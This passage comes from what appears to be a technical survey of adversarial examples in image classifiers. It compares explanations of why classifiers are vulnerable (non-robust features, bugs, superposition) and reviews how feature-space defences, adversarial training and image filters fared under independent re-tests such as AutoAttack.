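The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned what a person sees in the training images, it would have called cats "deer" and scored close to zero. The perturbations towards "deer" must therefore contain something that real photographs of deer also contain. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into nine classes, the network trained this way classified 64.4% correctly. The same architecture trained on ordinary images reached 95.3% on the first collection and 96.6% on Restricted ImageNet.

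When they chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy was higher, at 63.3% and 87.9%, but this result is less convincing because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. With random labels, the rest of the image is uncorrelated with the label, so a classifier could learn from that slight change. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled images, but only 6.8%, below chance, with the fixed relabelling. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed relabelling is therefore more reliable evidence.

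In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until its features in an adversarially trained network nearly matched those of $x$. They then gave it the label of $x$. Patterns that this network does not use come from the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set.

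| Training | Clean | Euclidean budget 0.25 | Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network somewhat robust, so neither the architecture nor the training method makes vulnerability unavoidable. However, this result may not extend to stronger attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that such networks had limited robustness against AutoAttack in the max norm.

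Li and colleagues also doubt that the non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks on the images matched to an ordinary network, using methods that learn without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 43% of what ordinary images gave, compared with 79% for images matched to a robust network. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This limits the sense in which the features are useful but doesn't undo the relabelling result, since the networks under attack mostly learn from labels too.

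### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and contain no useful pattern. He searched for perturbations that push the target network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the correct one. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time on the target network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

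Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on relabelled PGD images classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. A network trained on his images classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned what a person would see in the training images. An attacker who looks for flaws peculiar to one network can therefore find them easily, but PGD at least partly exploits something else.

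Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no faint patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its output on almost all test images. Stopping after one pass through the data left it robust. Nakkiran argues that the network needs a high Lipschitz constant to fit the wrong labels, because it must give some nearly identical images different labels. This is the clearest support for the discontinuity account among the controlled experiments, but the high Lipschitz constant comes from memorising noisy labels, not from compression or class separation.

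In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another reply, Eric Wallace attributes the relabelling result to distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old network from the old network's labels. Ilyas's group responds in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the result holds across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights, and that copying useful features is what they claim happens. Nakkiran's images are a good test of Wallace's idea because their labels also agree with the old network's answers, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

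Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, and say they never meant to deny it. But they claim that removing the bugs won't be enough, because useful non-robust features will remain.

### Removing the directions that matter most

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, reached a similar view by limiting the input directions available to trained networks. For each class, they moved images to a nearby point on the class's decision boundary and calculated how much the boundary curves there in each direction, averaging over many images. Most directions were almost flat, and moving an image along them hardly changed any class's score. Moving along the most curved directions steadily raised or lowered the score of one class, whatever the starting image. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding faint diamond stripes to images of deer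 and other animals made the network classify them as frogs.

Jetley and colleagues then deleted everything in each image except its component along chosen directions. The network often kept most of its accuracy with a fairly small number of the most curved directions, but very little with the same number of flat ones. Perturbations from standard attacks also lay mostly along the curved directions. When they confined an attack to directions that contributed little to accuracy, it needed much larger perturbations.

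If a network responds strongly to a direction, that direction is bound to be useful for an attack. It need not help the network classify ordinary images, because the network could respond strongly to patterns that photographs hardly ever contain. Jetley and colleagues largely rule out this possibility for the attacks they tested.

To measure accuracy and vulnerability together, they removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking them and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. They had computed the perturbations for AlexNet without this step. The table shows how often the perturbations changed the label, both at their original size and when the perturbations themselves were enlarged.

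| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy | Label changed, original size | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Shrinking to 200 pixels seems to give a lot of protection against perturbations of the original size, and it lowers accuracy by two points. The attack recovered when the perturbations were enlarged, though even at ten times the original size their norm was only about 2% of the image's. Because those columns allow larger perturbations, they don't show that shrinking is useless against perturbations of a fixed size. Jetley and colleagues also describe a more direct attack, which searches only the directions that survive the shrinking, and report that it works as well as before.

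They conclude that suppressing the vulnerable directions necessarily lowers accuracy. This holds for a network that already depends on those directions. A network trained on adversarial examples can learn to rely on other patterns instead. The adversarially trained network in the earlier table lost only 4.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 70.9 points of robust accuracy.

### More features than dimensions

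A third explanation connects vulnerability to compression without requiring steepness. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then partly activates the features that overlap with it, which is called interference. Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can deliberately make it add up.

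Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study this in a toy network. In its simplest form, the input has one number per class, giving the evidence for that class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to $h = W_e x$ and then computes a score $w_c \cdot h$ for each class $c$. To raise class $t$ above class $s$ with the shortest possible perturbation, an attacker should use

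$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

One of their examples squeezes three classes into two dimensions, with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the network uses the same directions to compute the scores, then

$$z_1 = x_1 + 0.71x_3, \qquad z_2 = x_2 - 0.71x_3.$$

Evidence for class 3 therefore raises the score of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. Take the input (0.4, 0.6, 0), which belongs to class 2. The formula gives an attack towards class 1 in the direction $(1, -1, \sqrt{2})$, which changes the evidence for class 3 the most. A step of length 0.12 produces (0.46, 0.54, 0.085). Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.52 for class 1 and 0.48 for class 2, so the network wrongly chooses class 1.

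With three dimensions, the network could give each class a direction perpendicular to the others. To change the network's answer, the attacker would then have to make $x_1$ larger than $x_2$, which would also change the correct label. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the toy network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The attack depends on more than the amount of compression. If $v_3$ is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the network still represents three classes in two dimensions, but evidence for class 3 raises the other two scores equally, so it does not help reverse their order.

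In larger toy networks, the directions PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula, compared with about 0 for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score gap, and PGD follows gradients. The effect of crowding is more informative. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes can't fully explain the drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions reached 87.2%.

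### From the toy network to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For every class other than the original and the new label, they compared the perturbation's effect on the class's score, estimated from the gradient, with the effect that the overlaps between class directions predict, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

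Overlaps between classes therefore shape attacks on real images when the layer is narrow. But part of the correlation is unavoidable, because an attack has to move the features towards the new class and away from the old one, and there are few ways to do that in two dimensions. The correlation also doesn't explain why a tiny change in the pixels moves the features far enough, which is the harder part of the problem.

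Widening the layer tests the explanation more directly, and the results give it little support. With a max-norm budget of 2/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, which is enough for each class to have its own direction. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that lost capacity isn't the cause of vulnerability. The figures also imply that crowding among the classes in the last layer isn't the main cause in these networks.

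Superposition could still matter in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the true features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) examines these layers with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each feature vector from a few of them. In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders rebuilt the features of more robust networks more accurately. Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage, an average of 126 entries were active for clean images and 351 after PGD, though only 128 after the fast gradient sign method.

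Both results fit with superposition but have other possible explanations. Robust networks may simply have fewer or simpler features, and an autoencoder may need more entries to represent any unfamiliar vector. In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that changing the amount of superposition changes vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduces superposition. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

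### Why attacks transfer

If perturbations exploit patterns in the data, they should transfer best between networks that learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. When trained normally instead, the architectures that had learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original ResNet-50. Five architectures are few, but Engstrom and colleagues report that the same relationship holds for Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer between networks and which networks don't learn from.

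On the superposition account, attacks transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the toy inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random initialisations arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%, and a correlation pattern that fully determined the arrangement raised it to 98%. Here too, transfer depends on the data the networks share.

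Networks can be vulnerable to the same input perturbations even when their internal features differ. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function, one of which has a rotated copy of the other's features. Every input perturbation transfers perfectly between them. A perturbation designed for one network's features has, on average, no effect when added to the other's. With 640 features, its typical effect on the second network is about 3% of its effect on the first, and is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the same one. In ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, image perturbations transferred well, but perturbations of internal features mostly did not, with occasional exceptions in the first layer tested.

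Transfer is therefore evidence that two networks' scores respond to similar changes in the image, not that the networks have steep places in the same part of feature space. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer particularly well, and attributes this to attacks on meaningful visual features that many networks use. If so, adversarial training changes which shared features an attacker exploits, but networks still share features that can be exploited.

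### Comparing the predictions

The table compares the three explanations. The linear account doesn't need its own row because it explains how small changes add up but not which patterns they follow.

| Explanation | Transfer between networks | Removing the attacked directions | Widening the feature layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental steep places | Rare | Accuracy should survive | Should help if compression causes the steepness |
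| Non-robust features | Common, if networks learn from similar data | Accuracy should fall | Little effect, since the patterns remain useful |
| Superposition | Common, if the data force similar arrangements | Accuracy should fall where useful features overlap | Should help once features no longer overlap |
| Result | Common for PGD, rare for Nakkiran's perturbations | Accuracy fell | Strong effect in toy networks, almost none in the vision transformer |

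Non-robust features fit the results for ordinary attacks best. The widening test is the weakest of the three because it changed only one layer, so any overlap in earlier layers remained.

The explanations are compatible in several ways. In the example with two numbers, the accurate classifier multiplies the faint number by 40, so its score is steep in that direction. A network that relies on a faint pattern has to amplify it, so ordinary training can produce steep functions even when nothing has gone wrong. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment combine small amounts of many useful features that interfere with one another. A new network could learn from such combinations only if it arranged its features much like the old one. Stevinson and colleagues did find similar overlaps between classes in vision transformers trained from different random starts.

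The explanations differ most in what would repair the network. Stopping training early was enough to make Nakkiran's black-and-white classifier robust, because its steepness came from fitting wrong labels. By contrast, a faint pattern that does predict the label will remain in cleaner data, and training only for accuracy will still favour using it.

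## Trials of defences that reshape the features

If attacks succeed by moving an image's features into another class's region, one remedy is to train the network to keep the classes further apart. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They think adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space.

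### Pushing the classes apart

Their method gives each class $j$ a centre $\mu_j$ in feature space, which the network learns along with its weights. For an image with features $z$ and label $y$, in a task with $k$ classes, the "prototype conformity" loss is

$$\|z-\mu_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|z-\mu_j\|_2+\|\mu_y-\mu_j\|_2\Big).$$

Mustafa and colleagues add a second loss to the usual one and apply it at three depths of a 110-layer network. Its first term pulls the features towards the centre of their own class, and its other terms push them away from the other centres and push the centres away from one another. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 0.01% under PGD. Applying the added loss only at the last feature layer raised this to 13.6%, and applying it at all three depths raised it to 27.2%. Adding adversarial training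 raised it to 46.7%.

They justify the method with a proposition about margins. Let $\lambda$ be the furthest that any permitted perturbation can move an image's features. If the closest samples of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, a classifier can separate them robustly. The reason is easiest to see for a classifier that picks the nearest centre. Suppose the features lie at distance $a$ from their own centre and $b$ from the nearest other one. After an attack, these distances are at most $a+\lambda$ and at least $b-\lambda$, so the label cannot change if

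$$b-a>2\lambda.$$

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test a published CIFAR-10 network trained with this loss, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 0.28%, compared with the reported 32.32%.

### What the margin leaves out

The proposition is correct, but the loss affects only one side of the inequality. It increases $b-a$ for clean images but does not limit $\lambda$.

If a network multiplies all its features and centres by ten, $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ also grow tenfold. Every image, perturbed or not, keeps its label, but the loss improves. For an image at distance 1 from its own centre and 10 from the others, with the centres 10 apart, the loss falls from −19 to −190. A network can therefore keep lowering this loss by scaling up its features, without becoming any more robust. Mustafa and colleagues measured accuracy but not $\lambda$, so it is unclear whether their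 network did this.

The original evaluation looked careful. When Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking, many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, attackers who knew the network beat those who didn't, and a large enough budget reduced the accuracy to zero. They also tried an adaptive attack that included the prototype loss, which lowered the accuracy by at most about two points.

But the search itself was weak. Their PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could change each input value by at most $\epsilon$, while the permitted range is $2\epsilon$ wide. From a random starting point, it often couldn't reach the far side of that range. AutoAttack's version of PGD takes 100 steps, starting with much larger ones. Even with the ordinary loss, it reduced the accuracy to 8.2%, and FAB, another of AutoAttack's four attacks, reduced it to 0.7%. The gradient-free Square Attack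 left the accuracy at 33.9%, so relying on it alone would have seemed to confirm the original claim.

### Fixing the centres in advance

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) use a loss that a network can't lower by scaling up its features. They fix the class centres before training, each at distance 10 from the origin, with the angles between them as large as possible. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2$, where $z$ is the image's feature vector and $\mu_y$ is the centre of its class. Robust learning seems to need more data than ordinary learning, and they hope that packing each class tightly around its centre will help by giving every image more neighbours of its own class.

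With ten classes, any two centres are 14.9 apart. If an image's features sit exactly on their centre, an attacker must move them at least 7.5 to get halfway to another centre. The longest perturbation within a budget of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the features have to change only about 4.3 times as fast as the image, which the loss does not prevent.

Croce and Hein tested two of these networks. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00% for the network trained without adversarial training, and from 55.0% to 43.48% for the one trained with it.

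The first network kept 89.5% accuracy against AutoAttack's PGD with the ordinary loss, but two of the other attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a collection of re-tests, explains why the ordinary loss works poorly here. The network's highest score was typically near 0 and the rest were near −200, which is roughly minus the squared distance between two centres. With a gap that large, the gradient of the ordinary loss rounds to zero. Rescaling the scores, which fixes some cases of gradient masking, only reduced the accuracy from 24% to 18%. A search that moved the features directly towards each of the other centres in turn reduced it to under 0.5%.

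The researchers who re-tested the defence write that the original evaluation contained no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues do describe attacks on their own distance loss, which reduced accuracy to about 25%. Those attacks either pushed the features away from the correct centre or pulled them towards one chosen wrong centre. Trying every wrong class is a stronger test, because the attacker needs only one of them to work.

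### Does adversarial training explain the difference?

Pang and colleagues ran the necessary control by comparing the two losses under adversarial training. Against 50 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 53.9% with the ordinary loss and 55.0% with the fixed-centre loss. The fixed-centre loss without adversarial training gave 24.8%, but the re-tests showed that almost none of that robustness was real. Adversarial training therefore accounts for nearly all of the remaining robustness.

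The two networks that Croce and Hein tested also differ in depth, with 110 and 32 layers. Depth is unlikely to be the cause, because the other re-test cut 24% to under 0.5%, and 24% is close to the original figure for a 32-layer network without adversarial training. Nobody ran AutoAttack on the control, so it is unknown whether the fixed centres improve on adversarial training by a point or two.

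The table shows how several defences fared in Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Adversarial training | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | Unclear | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Fixed centres | No | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Fixed centres | Yes | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Metric learning | Yes | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Curvature penalty | No | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | Yes | 47.04% | 44.04% |

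Mao and colleagues' metric-learning defence also arranges features by class, but it arranges those of attacked images. It beat Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, by 3.4 points. This lead isn't decisive, because another network that used only adversarial training reached 49.25% in the same tests.

The curvature penalty by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is the best evidence in the table for a geometric defence. It penalises sharp bends in the loss around each training image, and it kept most of its reported robustness even though it doesn't train on attacked images. Unlike the margin losses, it acts on how the network responds to small changes in the input. Geometry therefore seems to matter for defence, but the arrangement of clean features is the wrong part of it to control.

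### Limiting how far features can move

The most direct way to limit $\lambda$ is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Parseval networks, an early example, restrict the constant of every layer. The product of the layers' constants bounds the network's constant, so if each layer's is at most 1, the network's is too. This bound is far too loose to be of much use for ordinary networks, but it becomes useful when the designer keeps it small.

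Suppose the map from image to class scores has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant $L$, and the correct class leads every other by at least $g$. A perturbation $\delta$ can change the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$, so the label is safe if

$$g>\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

For $L=1$ and a max-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a lead of 2.46 is enough. Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies $L$ by ten and breaks the constraint. The network has to get its lead from differences between images that are already large, which is a real restriction.

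In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that defences with proofs, as a group, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. On MNIST, however, the most robust network in their tests had been trained to make proofs possible, by bounding its outputs over all permitted inputs. At a budget of 0.3, a proof showed that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%, whereas most defences have only an upper bound.

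### Cleaning and checking features inside the network

Another approach is to repair the disturbed features inside the network. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) inserts small denoising autoencoders between a network's layers. Each one adds noise to a layer's features and then tries to restore them. During training, it also learns to turn the features of attacked images into those of the clean originals.

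The idea is that natural data form a simpler shape in feature space than in pixel space, so stray points are easier to recognise there. An MNIST experiment by Lamb and colleagues supports this. When they shrank the autoencoder, its reconstruction error still distinguished attacked digits from clean ones in feature space, but soon stopped doing so in pixel space.

The gains in robustness were small:

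- On MNIST, with PGD and a budget of 0.1, accuracy rose from 96.98% with adversarial training alone to 98.09%.
- On Fashion-MNIST, with the same attack, it rose from 77.90% to 79.54%.
- On CIFAR-10, with the one-step attack and a budget of 0.03, it rose from 79.34% to 81.80%. An autoencoder that cleaned the image instead, but learned from differences in features, reached 79.77%.

The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret. At ten times the budget, the adversarially trained network scored 79.57% and the fortified one 80.47%, so the much stronger attack did hardly any more damage. Lamb and colleagues used the same one-step attack for training and testing, and the networks may simply have learned to handle that attack. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD succeeded with a large enough budget, which is some evidence against gradient masking there.

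How much the cleaning itself contributes is also doubtful. On MNIST, against the one-step attack at 0.3, adversarial training alone gave 96.36% accuracy, fortification without the attacked features gave 96.46%, and fortification with them gave 97.97%. But Lamb and colleagues also found that changing the function each unit applies to its input could raise adversarial training alone to 99.2%, a larger gain than fortification gave. They acknowledge that they have shown a benefit from fortification only in combination with adversarial training.

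It is also hard to choose which layer to clean, because stray features are easier to spot in later layers, but by then an attack may have made them look natural. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning at several depths. Sabour and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difficulty is serious, since they could alter a photograph so that its deep features nearly matched those of a photograph of something else.

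Feature denoising, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds blocks to the network that replace each feature with a weighted average of features elsewhere in the same image. The averaging is meant to suppress the scattered noise that attacks cause in the feature maps. On ImageNet, their network was 55.7% accurate against ten steps of PGD and 42.6% accurate against 2,000. They trained the whole network adversarially, so these figures don't measure the effect of the blocks alone.

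Defences that leave the feature extractor unchanged and add a more sophisticated classifier or rejection rule after it have done worse. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tests a generative classifier, which compares how well each class accounts for an input and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, the classifier's designers ran it on features from an ordinary pretrained network. The attack ignored most of the defence and searched for a perturbation that gave an image the same pretrained features as an image from another class. It succeeded every time. The robot's rejection rule has the same weakness. These results support Biggio and Roli's warning that a rule applied after the features are computed cannot undo what happened earlier.

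### Defences that add jumps

Some defences put real discontinuities into the features. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its most active units and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which units stay active, making the features jump. Xiao and colleagues designed the network this way to make gradients useless to an attacker.

The originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The re-test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reduced these to 0% and 0.16%. Its attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image instead of following it at a single point. The averaging smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope.

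The second result is surprising because adversarial training normally makes a network considerably more robust. The jumps may have created new errors close to the images. But they would also have made the attack used in training less effective, so the network never received perturbations strong enough to learn from. The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, also introduce jumps, but much smaller ones and only after training. They take an adversarially trained network, freeze it, and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every feature channel over the training images. Before each activation function, they then replace a feature value $v$ with

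$$v' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |v-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Values near the mean are common and so carry little information. Removing small variations around the mean should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, while leaving attackers fewer variations to exploit. At the edge of the band where these variations are removed, the output jumps by $\alpha\sigma$.

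On the best CIFAR-10 network then available, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. The best ImageNet network went from 59.56% to 62.12%. The band has to be narrow. For another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy against AutoAttack's PGD peaked at 74.7% with $\alpha=0.25$, up from 73.9%, and fell to 72.4% with $\alpha=0.5$. Amini and colleagues found no benefit for networks without adversarial training.

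The gradient is zero inside the band, and Amini and colleagues concede that their method masks gradients. They report that it also helps against gradient-free attacks, and that an adaptive attack lowers accuracy only slightly, leaving it well above the original network's. This is reasonable evidence, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is only 1.6 points, and AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of discontinuous networks. One k-winners-take-all network had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 8% under a longer run of Square Attack on a sample of 500 images. An independent adaptive attack could plausibly remove most of the gain.

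### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits neither of the two categories neatly, since it searches the input space but changes the features. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner step looks for the perturbation that does the most harm, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. The formula contains no centres, margins or distances between features.

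Adversarial training, which trains a network against the worst perturbations, reduces feature movement in the directions that close the score gap, which the margin losses don't address. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, it is hard to perturb an image so that an adversarially trained network gives it the scores of an image from another class, although this is easy with ordinary networks. The method offers no guarantee, because the search for the worst perturbation during training usually takes only about ten steps and can miss it.

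Progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has come mainly from using this method with more data and larger networks. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, trained with additional unlabelled images, reached 59.5%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a very large network that reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, after training on 500 million samples, most of them pictures from generative models. Amini and colleagues modified this network to get 75.28%, which in 2024 put them at the top of RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack.

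### How much room is left

To find out how far adversarial training could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted the loss with formulas such as

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training samples. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The generated images' quality affects both $B$ and $E$. Even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing, the fitted formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

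Matching human performance by scale alone is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024, which is hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the results for one family of networks and one training recipe, so a better method could make it irrelevant. They also found some waste in the existing recipe. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computing, was about one point more robust.

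Part of the remaining gap is due to the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like the wrong class. Attacks on a robust network apparently have to use patterns that people can also see.

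If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the study was very small and the attack targeted the network rather than people. Of the network's errors, 727 are on invalid images, and the other 1,902 (72%) are on images that still show the right class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the human estimate is 96.5%.

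## Trials of image filters and denoisers

Putting a filter in front of an existing classifier takes much less computation than adversarial training, and researchers proposed many such defences from 2014 onwards. Most seemed to work until someone attacked the filter and the classifier together.

### A filter and a classifier are one function

An informed attacker targets the combined function $f(T(x))$, where $T$ is the filter and $f$ the classifier. The filter protects an image only if it removes enough of the perturbation that the classifier's answer doesn't change.

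Suppose the correct class leads by a score of 2, and a perturbation of length 1 in the worst direction would change that lead by 20. An attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.5 can then change the lead by 10. A filter that removes 70% of the perturbation leaves a length of 0.15, which still changes the lead by 3 and flips the label. The filter raises the length of the shortest successful perturbation from 0.1 to 0.33, but that is still well within the attacker's limit. To keep the label correct, the filter would have to remove more than 80% of the perturbation, or the classifier used with this filter would have to be about a third less steep.

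Even this is optimistic, because no real filter shrinks every perturbation equally. Blurring removes fine speckle but hardly affects a gradual change in brightness. If a filter removes 70% of typical perturbations, an attacker who knows the filter will look for unusual ones that it lets through.

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to remove adversarial perturbations, and it worked even on perturbations made for other networks. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one network, they succeeded with smaller perturbations than they had needed against the classifier alone. The autoencoder had added new places where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. They concluded that designers should train the whole system together.

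### Compressing images and swapping pixels

JPEG compression is a filter already available on most computers. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tried it as a defence in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* because nearly all image collections consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation probably takes an image out of the set of JPEG images, so compressing the image again might return it to that set.

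They used OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 58% on clean images, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method.

| Change per number (0–255 scale) | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked and then compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid much of the damage from the smallest perturbation but not from the larger ones, though these were also barely visible. Dziugaite and colleagues called it "far from a solution" and said they didn't understand why it worked. They did rule out the possibility that it works by masking the perturbation with noise. For each attacked image, they took the changes that compression makes, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back, and accuracy fell from 23% to 7%. Rounding may be part of the explanation. Most of the fine patterns in a photograph are weak enough that compression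 rounds them to zero, and they remain so after a small perturbation.

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), Das and colleagues describe a perturbation that made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 100, and compressing the image restored the right answer. But Akhtar and Mian point out in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. They also cite Shin and Song, who built perturbations that survive JPEG compression.

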